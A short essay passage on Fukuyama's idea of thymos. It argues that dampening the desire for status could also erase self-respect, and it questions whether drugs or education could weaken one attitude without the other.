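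Reducing the desire for status too much could remove self-respect along with envy. Fukuyama credits *thymos* with both conquest and the courage of the Chinese students who stood up to tanks in Tiananmen Square, demanding to be treated as free people. Someone with no concern for her standing might not object to being cheated or ignored. The safest change would make her less eager to be other people's superior but still unwilling to be their inferior. Nobody knows whether a drug or an education could weaken one of these attitudes without weakening the other.
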